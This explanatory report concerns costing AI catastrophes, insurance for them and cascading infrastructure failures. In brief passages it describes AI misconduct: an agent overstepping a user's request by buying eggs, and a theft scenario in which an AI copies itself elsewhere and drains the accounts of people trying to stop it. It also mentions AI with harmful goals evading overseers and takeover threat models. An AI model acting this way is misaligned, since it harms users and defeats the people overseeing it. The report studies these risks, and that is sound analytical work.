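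Valuing each life at $14.2 million changes how extinction compares with other disasters. In Stix and colleagues' results, extinction costs 38 times as much as a pandemic like COVID-19, so a 1% chance of extinction has the same expected loss as a 38% chance of such a pandemic. With lives valued this way, if the pandemic killed 20 million people, their deaths would add $284 trillion to its $14.4 trillion cost, and extinction would cost about 570 times as much as the pandemic.

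A total of $170 quadrillion is 350 times the world's wealth, so no one could pay it. The value of a statistical life is better suited to small changes in risk, and Jones (2025) uses it that way in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. At Posner's $50,000 per life, it would be worth $500. Jones concludes that spending 5% of national output each year on reducing catastrophic risk could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

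None of these totals deals properly with permanence. Leigh writes the welfare of society as

W = E[ ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt ]

where E is the expected value, the integral runs over all future time, c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the future is discounted. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A pandemic or depression lowers c_t for some years. Extinction sets S_t to 0 for good, and everything after that date disappears from the sum. How much this adds depends on ρ. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5%, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept. Posner's doubling of the death toll is a crude substitute for this calculation.

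### The chart and its three classes

Stix and colleagues placed the 12 scenarios on a chart with severity on one axis and persistence on the other, both from 0 to 100. Because the costs vary so widely, the scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds 6.8 points. On this scale, a pandemic like COVID-19 scores 89, only 11 points below extinction. Raising the value of a life from $50,000 to $14.2 million would add 17 points to extinction's score, so even large errors look small on the chart.

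They then divided loss of control into three classes. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent once spent $31 on a dozen eggs when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest ones. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and the other four are strict.

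Stix and colleagues set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 on the chart. They started with a $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had used to identify events of national importance in its *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011). Adjusted for inflation, the figure is close to the thresholds in state AI laws. DHS set a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and used deaths or injuries instead for some other events. Using the $100 million threshold would not reclassify any of the 12 scenarios, but a real AI failure that cost $500 million would count as bounded loss of control rather than a deviation. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe, so they drew the upper boundary only as an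 illustration.

They infer from the chart that researchers who describe loss of control concretely mostly mean the bounded kind. That may be true of the 12 scenarios, but those 12 are weak evidence about the 28 they could not cost. The number of extinction scenarios is also hard to interpret because, as they note, extinction is unusually easy to cost.

### Using money to measure persistence

Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to cover both stopping the AI system and interrupting the harm it has already set in motion. Because the published scenarios give few details about persistence, Stix and colleagues scored it with the same dollar figure they used for severity. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the persistence axis adds no information.

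The theft scenario, for example, scores 64 for persistence, the lowest of the 12, because the AI system steals only about $3 billion. Yet the system sounds very hard to stop, since it copies itself onto other computers and people who try to stop it find their bank accounts empty. Similarly, if an AI program wasted $50 million of electricity a year and nobody could ever remove it, its total cost would take 28 years to reach $1.4 billion. Until then it would count as a deviation, the class for events that are easy to contain. An AI trading failure that lost $10 billion in an hour and then stopped would score 68, higher than either.

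The power outage and the takeover compared earlier are also hard to tell apart on this chart, because they would score 73 and 70 and both would be bounded.

Stix and colleagues defend money as a proxy by arguing that costs rise when a disaster harms more people or harms them more badly, citing research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes. For persistence, they cite evidence that longer blackouts, heat waves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones. Economic estimates are also standardized and easy to find. This defense is reasonable for comparing events of the same kind, since a two-week blackout will normally cost more than a one-week blackout in the same city. It is much weaker for comparing a blackout with a theft, because the total cost depends on the damage per day as well as the number of days.

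They concede that money may be an imperfect proxy for severity and suggest two alternatives, both of which would need much more research. One would score the harm to each affected person's health from 0 to 1, so the $3 billion theft would score close to zero. The other would measure wellbeing, which could capture the years of distrust in the email scenario instead of a year's medical bills, and might even quantify life after a takeover. Persistence would still need its own unit, such as the months it takes to shut down the AI system.

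## Estimating a distribution of losses without past events

Stix and colleagues gave each scenario a single cost, sometimes with a range around it. But events of the same kind can turn out very differently. A cyberattack on a power grid might end within a day or leave a country without power for months. Insurers therefore estimate a distribution, which gives a probability for every size of loss. They normally build it from records of past claims, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers have to borrow the shape of the distribution from other disasters or ask experts for estimates.

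### Frequency and severity

Insurers estimate how many events will happen in a period separately from how much each will cost. If N is the number of events in a year and Z is the loss from each, the year's total is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Both N and Z vary by chance. In the simplest version, events arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and the size of a loss doesn't depend on the number of events. The expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. If large AI accidents happened once every two years and cost $11 billion each, on average, the expected loss would be $5.5 billion a year.

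To see how bad the worst years could be, an analyst has a computer draw the number of events in a year, N, at random, draw a loss for each event, add up the losses, and repeat this for many thousands of simulated years. The results form an exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any chosen amount in a year. An insurer can use the curve to decide how much money to keep in reserve, and a government can look up the chance of losses passing $1 billion or $100 billion. In the survey of 272 experts, respondents estimated the chance of each of five levels of harm, which gives a few rough points on such a curve.

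### Why rare events dominate the average

The average depends heavily on the curve's tail, the part that covers rare and very large losses. A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds z is

P(Z > z) = (m / z)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is an exponent. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. The mean is a × m / (a − 1) when a is greater than 1. With a minimum loss of $1 billion, the results are:

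| Exponent a | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $100 billion | Share of the mean from losses over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion | 1 in 158 | 63% |
| 1 | $2 billion | No finite value | 1 in 100 | – |

The median hardly changes from row to row, so ordinary events provide little information about the mean. When a is 1.1, a record of 50 past events has a 73% chance of containing no loss over $100 billion, even though such losses account for most of the mean. Averaging the losses in that record would probably underestimate the mean by a lot.

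At a = 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add $2.3 billion to the mean. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also add $2.3 billion. Every further tenfold step adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. When a is below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

Two distributions with the same mean can also have very different tails. In an exponential distribution with a mean of $11 billion, the chance of a loss over $100 billion is about 1 in 9,000, and a loss over $1 trillion is practically impossible. In the Pareto distribution with the same mean, the chance of a loss over $1 trillion is about 1 in 2,000.

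Real losses have a ceiling, so their mean is always finite. If no event can destroy more than the world's total wealth, which Stix and colleagues put at $487 trillion, the mean is $8.3 billion when a is 1.1, $14 billion when a is 1, and $1.4 trillion when a is 0.5. In the last case, doubling the ceiling would raise the mean by about 41%, so an analyst who thinks the tail is that heavy has to base the estimate of the mean largely on a judgment about the worst possible event.

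### What wars and pandemics suggest

Some historical disasters seem to have tails that heavy. Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) analyzes battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the larger wars, the fitted curve has an exponent of about 0.53, so wars that kill at least ten times as many people are about 30% as common. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) covers 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and also finds an exponent below 1. In both cases, the true average death toll is finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but the average of past death tolls is a poor estimate of it.

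Corral disputed the result for epidemics in *Tail of the Distribution of Fatalities in Epidemics* (2021), which reanalyzed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution could fit them equally well. A lognormal distribution also allows very large events, but its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail, and its mean is always finite. The two distributions are hard to tell apart because they differ mostly in how often the very largest events happen, and only a handful of those are on record. Historians' estimates of the death tolls of ancient and medieval plagues are also rough.

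Applying either curve to AI requires further justification. Epidemics can become enormous because each infected person can infect others, and wars can because each attack can provoke another. An AI-assisted pandemic would spread the same way, so a heavy tail is a reasonable starting assumption. But an AI system that steals from one bank can take no more than the bank holds. A single exponent for "AI catastrophe" would combine losses that can spread with losses that have a fixed limit.

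### Writing disasters and then pricing them

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate losses from events that have never happened. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Analysts who rely on history consider only the first kind, and tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

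In this procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price. The agency could be a government office, an insurer or a nonprofit. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. They also keep updating their estimates for events that have really happened. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and then writes another story.

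In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a laboratory, and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway shuts down.

To combine the estimates, the agency multiplies the yearly frequency of each kind of event by its average loss and adds the results:

expected yearly loss = Σ (frequency × average loss), over observed and imagined events

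Suppose the underwriters think that an attack like this would happen once a century and cost $50 billion (both figures are invented). It would add $500 million to the expected yearly loss. Analysts who skip the exercise may still think of some of these events on their own. If those events account for a fifth of the $500 million, the analysts' estimate leaves out $400 million a year.

The stories can also help people prevent disasters. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include a point where someone could have stopped the loss. In the subway case, a monitoring system might detect the terrorist's questions to the AI system, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients. Underwriters could price the story with and without that step, and the difference would be an estimate of the precaution's value.

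Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers separate from the underwriters so that skeptical underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a very low frequency. But if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, a single story could push the estimated risk past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is more likely early on, when there are few other estimates to offset it.

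The mathematical case for the method is weaker than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues show that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the exercise's own estimate. If the subway attack would really cost $5 billion rather than $50 billion, its true contribution would be $50 million a year, and the analysts who counted $100 million would be closer than the underwriters who counted $500 million. They do allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but they assume that the errors average out to zero, so in their analysis the errors make the result less certain but don't bias it.

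They also assume that the average loss is finite, and their formulas for the estimate's precision need a finite variance. A Pareto distribution has a finite variance only when a is greater than 2, and every exponent in the table above is 2 or less. They also assume that events occur independently. They acknowledge that real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose a method its overseers had not imagined. For that reason, they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

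### Copying the terrorism exercise

American insurers already do part of this work for terrorism. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks had made terrorism seem uninsurable. Under the Act, the federal government pays most of the insured losses from an attack above a certain size. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual "data call", in which it now asks insurers how much a hypothetical attack would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

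In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates and describes the buildings affected. Insurers estimate property damage, disability claims and other losses, and calculate how much they and the government would each pay. One modeled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

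Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 in the 2023 exercises at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market whose scenarios include a cyberattack on payment systems. The whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version could probably be cheap too.

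An AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a single plane crash. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would still be of kinds that insurers know how to estimate. A factory loses the same output in a blackout whether an AI system or a storm caused it. They also point out that terrorism insurance, considered a lost cause in late 2001, is now a thriving industry. But that industry grew with a government promise to pay for the largest losses, so its success is weak evidence that its loss estimates are accurate. There is also no way to check an estimate for a scenario that has never occurred.

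The data call would also need two changes before it could produce a full distribution of losses for AI. Insurers currently estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and an AI version would need both. They also count only what they and the government would have to pay under existing policies. If those policies exclude AI, the estimate could be close to zero for an event that ruins thousands of companies, so an AI version would have to include uninsured losses.

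### Separating the harm that AI adds

People commit cybercrime without AI, so a distribution of losses from AI should count only the harm that AI adds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this added harm so they can compare the thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. They build on a six-step method from Murray and colleagues (2025), which starts with describing scenarios and ends with estimating expected harm.

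For each way of carrying out an attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI assistance and once for a world with it. The difference, summed over all kinds of attack, is the harm due to AI. An attack usually has several stages, such as getting into a network and then taking control of it. It fails if any stage fails, so its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

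Here is an example with invented numbers. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at an attack with three stages, which succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, so the overall chance of success is 2%. If each success does $10 million of damage, the yearly harm is $200 million. If AI then doubles the number of attempts and raises the last stage's chance of success from 10% to 15%, the yearly harm rises to $600 million, of which AI accounts for $400 million.

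Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how widely the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and below 1 if only vetted customers can. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, can raise the multiplier above 1 because users can then remove the safeguards. A multiplier of 0.25 would reduce the added harm in the example to $100 million.

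The numbers for a real model come from indicators of what the model can do, such as test scores. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues base the chance of success partly on how many steps of a 32-step attack an AI system completes in a simulated corporate network. But attacking a simulation is different from attacking a company with a security team, and they describe all their probabilities, attack volumes and release multipliers as illustrative.

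The baseline is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, far lower because many victims never report a crime and the FBI's figures do not cover the whole world. If AI raised the baseline by 1%, the added harm would be $5 billion a year, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The $500 billion is a yearly total that includes spending on defense, so it is not directly comparable to California's threshold, which applies to a single incident.

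In their main calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attacks and the chance that they succeed, but hold the harm per success constant. This leaves out the possibility that matters most for a catastrophe, that AI could make a single attack much larger. The result is also an average, so an extra $5 billion a year could mean 5,000 additional frauds of $1 million each, or a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster.

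Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to support a numerical estimate, as Murray and colleagues had expected. Cybercrime leaves a large statistical record (the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024), but deliberate releases of a pathogen are so rare that nobody can estimate from past cases how many attempts to expect each year or how often they would succeed. Tests of AI systems fill only part of the gap. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 exercise at the research organization RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to an AI model made little difference to their plans. Even a clear result of this kind would apply only to the models of the time, and a written plan is weak evidence of whether the group could make the pathogen or how many people it would kill. Because none of the three terms has a defensible value,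 multiplying them would not give a defensible estimate.

### False precision

The main objection to pricing invented scenarios is that a guess can be mistaken for a measurement. An underwriter's estimate of $50 billion may end up in a law or a budget without its uncertainty, even if it is a guess. Adding details can make this problem worse, because they may make a scenario seem more believable even though each one can only make it less likely. The chance that a bomb goes off on one particular street corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero, so an underwriter who gives that scenario a meaningful frequency is pricing a wider class of attacks. Two underwriters may have different classes in mind. If the classes behind different scenarios overlap, adding up the scenarios counts some losses twice.

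Carpenter and colleagues argue that the scenarios would help people prepare for disasters even if the estimates were noisy, because working through the scenarios prompts people to think of countermeasures. For example, a city can discover that its hospitals share one backup supplier without knowing whether the loss would be $5 billion or $50 billion. Comparisons can also be more reliable than totals, since an error in the assumed cost of a day without power affects the estimates with and without spare transformers in the same way.

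The objection is much stronger against a single total. Suppose experts disagree about whether the exponent in the Pareto example is 2, 1.5 or 1.1. They could average the three means and report $5.3 billion, but this would hide the disagreement. If they gave even a small probability to an exponent of 1 or below, with no ceiling on losses, the average would be infinite. It would be more honest to report that the chance of losing more than $100 billion is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 158. A government can still check whether a precaution is worth its cost at both ends of this wide range.

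Ranges of this kind don't cover events that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues leave such events out of their estimate. The total from the scenarios is therefore a minimum only if the estimates for the imagined events are not too high.

### What insurers do in practice

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their decisions are a useful check on estimates by people who have nothing at stake. Allen (2026) found in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report, that more than 60 property and casualty insurers had filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to about $300 million of cover.

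Allen explains the retreat with a standard list of nine conditions that a risk should meet before private companies can insure it. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged in October 2025 that generative AI clearly failed three of them. One was the maximum possible loss, which insurers cannot bound. Another was information asymmetry, because customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. Allen names the third as loss frequency in his summary but as average loss in his detailed discussion.

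Allen argues that AI has no stable average loss, citing cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Other cases include a $25 million fraud that used a faked video and a defamation suit seeking $110 million from Google. The range is wide partly because people call many different kinds of claim AI losses. An insurer might find each kind easier to price separately.

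Past claims are also becoming less useful because the technology changes so fast. Allen quotes William Altman of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, who explains that ransomware gangs once had to pay a team, which limited how many attacks were worth running.

If AI does the team's work for almost nothing, small businesses become worth attacking too. This raises the number of attempts in the formula above, and claims from earlier years no longer show by how much.

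In a prospectus filed on October 26, 2026, before a planned public sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of the company's copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

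A prospectus is weak evidence about the size of a catastrophe. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. The copyright settlement is firmer evidence, but it shows only that a loss of $1.5 billion can exceed one company's insurance cover.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The wider cost could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew, businesses adopted less AI and investors left the industry. Most of that wider cost would come from people's reaction to the disaster. The company also has an interest in persuading businesses that they need cover.

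Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million, and an insurer can safely cover it. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a defect that causes every one of them to lose $1 million. The expected total is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

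## How one infrastructure failure spreads to others

The 10,000 businesses in the insurer's example lose money together because they share one defect. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many components fail at once because they share a weakness or a supplier. Losses can also grow through a cascade, in which one failure causes others in the components or sectors that depend on it. The two kinds of failure need different defenses. A power company can sometimes stop a cascade by disconnecting its network from a failing neighbor, but disconnecting doesn't help if both networks run the same faulty software.

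### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four classes. Electricity and communications provide examples of each:

| Kind of dependence | What links the two | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Resources or equipment | A mobile phone mast runs on power from the grid |
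| Cyber | Data | Grid operators use a communications network to monitor and control substations |
| Geographic | Location | Power and telephone lines cross the same bridge, so its collapse cuts both |
| Logical | Human decisions, rules or markets | People whose home internet fails switch to their phones and congest the mobile network |

Electricity and communications are interdependent because the physical link runs one way and the cyber link runs the other. The bridge is a borderline case. Fraunhofer's *Geographical Dependency* notes that some researchers would call its collapse a common-cause failure, because neither line depends on the other.

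Logical links, which cover regulations, prices, staffing and management decisions, are the hardest to model. None of these appear on a map of cables and pipes. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) complain that analysts classify logical links as "human factors" and rarely include them.

### Branching and overload

The simplest model of a cascade, a branching process, counts failures and ignores where they happen. Each failure causes r further failures on average. The first failure causes r others, those cause r² between them, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

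1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each failure directly causes r others on average, the expected total, including the first failure, is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. Small reductions in r therefore prevent many failures when r is close to 1. Cutting r from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents only one in eleven of the failures that each failure would directly cause, but it reduces the expected total tenfold. If r is 1 or more, only the size of the system limits the expected total.

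Most cascades are much smaller than the average. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean r, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, even when r is 0.99. A few huge cascades account for most of the average of 100 failures. The first failure causes no others in 41% of cases when r is 0.9 and in 37% when r is 0.99, so an operator could have a long list of minor faults and still not know which value applies to its system.

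In practice, r changes as a cascade grows. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes how each failure weakens the system and makes the next one more likely. For example, r might start at 0.5 and rise above 1 after a dozen failures.

Overload models explain one way a failure spreads. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally, and each carries 80 units but could carry 95. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 89 units each and the power stays on. If two fail, the other eight would have to carry 100 each, so they all disconnect. If each line had started with 60 units, the group would have survived three failures but not four. In a real grid, most of a failed line's load moves to a few nearby lines, so an overload can travel across the grid. Operators can interrupt it by deliberately cutting off some customers, which is called load shedding.

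### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled a pair of networks such as power stations and the computers that control them. Every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and the other way round. A node works only while it belongs to its network's core, the one large group of nodes that are still connected to each other. A cascade then goes as follows:

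1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, along with their partners in B.
2. The losses cut some surviving nodes off from A's core. These fail too, and so do their partners in B.
3. Those new losses cut more nodes off from B's core, and their partners in A fail.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes fail.

Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average of k links per node, and a share p of the nodes survives step 1. The share still working at the end is

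P = p(1 − f)², where f = exp(−kp(1 − f)²)

Here f is the chance that a surviving node is cut off from its own network's core. The term (1 − f) is squared because a node and its partner must both stay connected. The equations have a solution with P above zero only if p is at least 2.4554/k. A standalone network of the same kind keeps a core as long as p is above 1/k.

If nodes have four links on average, the single network needs just over 25% of its nodes to survive, and the pair needs 61.4%. The single network therefore keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have gone, while the pair loses its core at about 39%. The equations give these results for k = 4:

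| Nodes removed at random | Nodes in the core of a single network | Nodes working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually. The pair also shrinks at first, but once 38% of the nodes are gone, removing another 1% destroys the remaining 37%. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual collapse in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. An operator who watched the pair decline from 96% to 37% could easily expect the next small loss to do only a little more damage.

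Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, or nodes with very many links, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it. In a single network, by contrast, having a few hubs makes the network better able to survive random failures.

The sharp threshold depends on idealized assumptions. It is exact only for infinitely large networks and blurs in smaller ones. In the model, every node also depends completely on a partner, although many phone masts have backup batteries. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up with nearly the same title, also covers cases in which only some nodes depend on the other network.

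### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, all the power each country was using, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing on their findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage.

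Generators help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

On 28 April 2025, failures spread across Spain's power grid in less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Badajoz lost another 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and five provinces lost 928 megawatts within the next second. These losses equalled about 8% of Spain's demand. By 12:33:21, all of Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The exact order of events is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes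 the investigating panel's warning that some plants had no fault recordings and that many clocks did not agree closely enough.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it is meant for a grid with too little generation. Disconnecting customers does not lower high voltage and can raise it, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators connected them by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Preparing only for cascades like the overload example, where lines fail because they carry too much power, would not have provided the right defense here.

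The collapse stopped near the French border once the lines to France had disconnected. Only a small area of southwestern France lost power, briefly, and there was no noticeable disturbance in the rest of Europe. This made recovery easier, because Spain could use power from its neighbors to restart its grid. Operators re-energized part of the French link at 13:35, about an hour after the collapse, according to Modern Power Systems. In Portugal, two power stations that can start without outside electricity were running by 17:26. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22, after about 12 hours, and Spain's at around 04:00. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025), more than 18 hours after a collapse that took less than half a minute.

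### How the blackout reached the phones

The blackout spread to communications over hours instead of seconds, because many phone masts had backup power. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, tracked this in Portugal using signal data from phones. The share of users without service rose from under 0.1% before the blackout to over 10% two hours after it began, and to more than a third by late evening. Demand on mobile networks also surged as home internet connections failed, just as mobile operators were switching off 5G to save battery power.

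The share of customers who lost service varied widely by company. At the worst point, about 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and more than 90% at DIGI. MEO had large batteries at many sites, while DIGI's new network had little backup power. DIGI's service remained severely disrupted for more than a day, well after the electricity had returned, and Kehoe suspects that central equipment in Lisbon had failed. The emergency number, 112, was hard to reach from landlines but still worked wherever one mobile network survived, according to a regulator's report described in Lusa's *Portugal* (2025).

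The failure spread in one direction, from the power grid to the phone network. ENTSO-E's panel did not identify phone failures as a cause of the blackout, so the feedback between networks that drives Buldyrev and colleagues' model played no known part in the collapse. That feedback could matter more in a longer outage, when the crews restarting a grid need working phones and the batteries have run out.

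### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers was a common-cause failure. The computers did not infect each other. Each received the same file from the same company and crashed on its own, so r between computers was zero. The branching formula still applies if it allows for more than one initial failure:

expected total = initial failures / (1 − r)

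A cascade starts with a few failures that spread, whereas a common cause can make many systems fail directly, so the total harm can be enormous even if nothing spreads. In this case, some of the harm also spread to services that depended on the failed systems, as airlines canceled flights because they could not check in passengers or assign crews.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet downloaded it. Computers that had already crashed could not start up properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Six days later, about 97% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were back online. The harmful process had low persistence, because one company could stop it quickly, but the repairs still took days.

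### Why a map of connections is not enough

Buldyrev and colleagues' model is purely topological, meaning that whether a node works depends only on its connections. That was not true in either outage. Spanish generators with intact connections shut down because the voltage was too high, and the crashed Windows computers were still connected to their networks. Equipment can also keep working after it loses its connections. Portuguese phone masts kept running without the grid until their batteries ran out, and Portugal restored its power from two separate "islands" of working grid. The model would count a small island around a power station as failed because it treats everything outside the main core that way.

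Functional-dependency models start from what each component needs to work. In *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026) give every component one of three states: 2 for fully working, 1 for reduced operation and 0 for failed. Under a typical rule, a communications node works only if it gets power from a substation and has a link to equipment further up the network. The computer sets a few components to 0 or 1, then applies all the rules repeatedly until no component changes state.

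One study used nearly 1.4 million records of American power outages from 2015 to 2023 to find counties with severe outages year after year, and grouped most of them into 21 regions. It then simulated an outage for each region 30 times on a standard test grid with 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Simulations for larger regions began with more damaged buses, up to ten. In the worst scenarios, communications components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the buses, which a model of the power grid alone would not have shown.

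Ganbold and colleagues also ranked components by how much protecting each one would shrink the cascades. Their top 15 differs mostly in order from a list based on connections alone, since 12 components appear on both lists but only two have the same rank. The more useful result is that protecting some communications nodes achieved almost nothing, probably because they sit on rings where traffic can go the other way around. Protecting gateways with no alternative route helped more.

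The test grid does not represent any real utility, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also does not include restoration times. Its reduced-operation state could represent a phone mast on battery power, but the results would not show whether the battery lasts four hours or forty. Battery life accounted for much of the difference between MEO and its competitors.

### Shared AI models

AI could make common-cause failures larger by giving separate organizations the same dependency. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, notes that many operators may rely on the same underlying model or AI supplier. A water company and a railway that share no cables could both use the same AI model through the same cloud provider. A bad update or an outage at that provider would affect both at once, and neither company's map of its physical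 connections would show the shared dependency.

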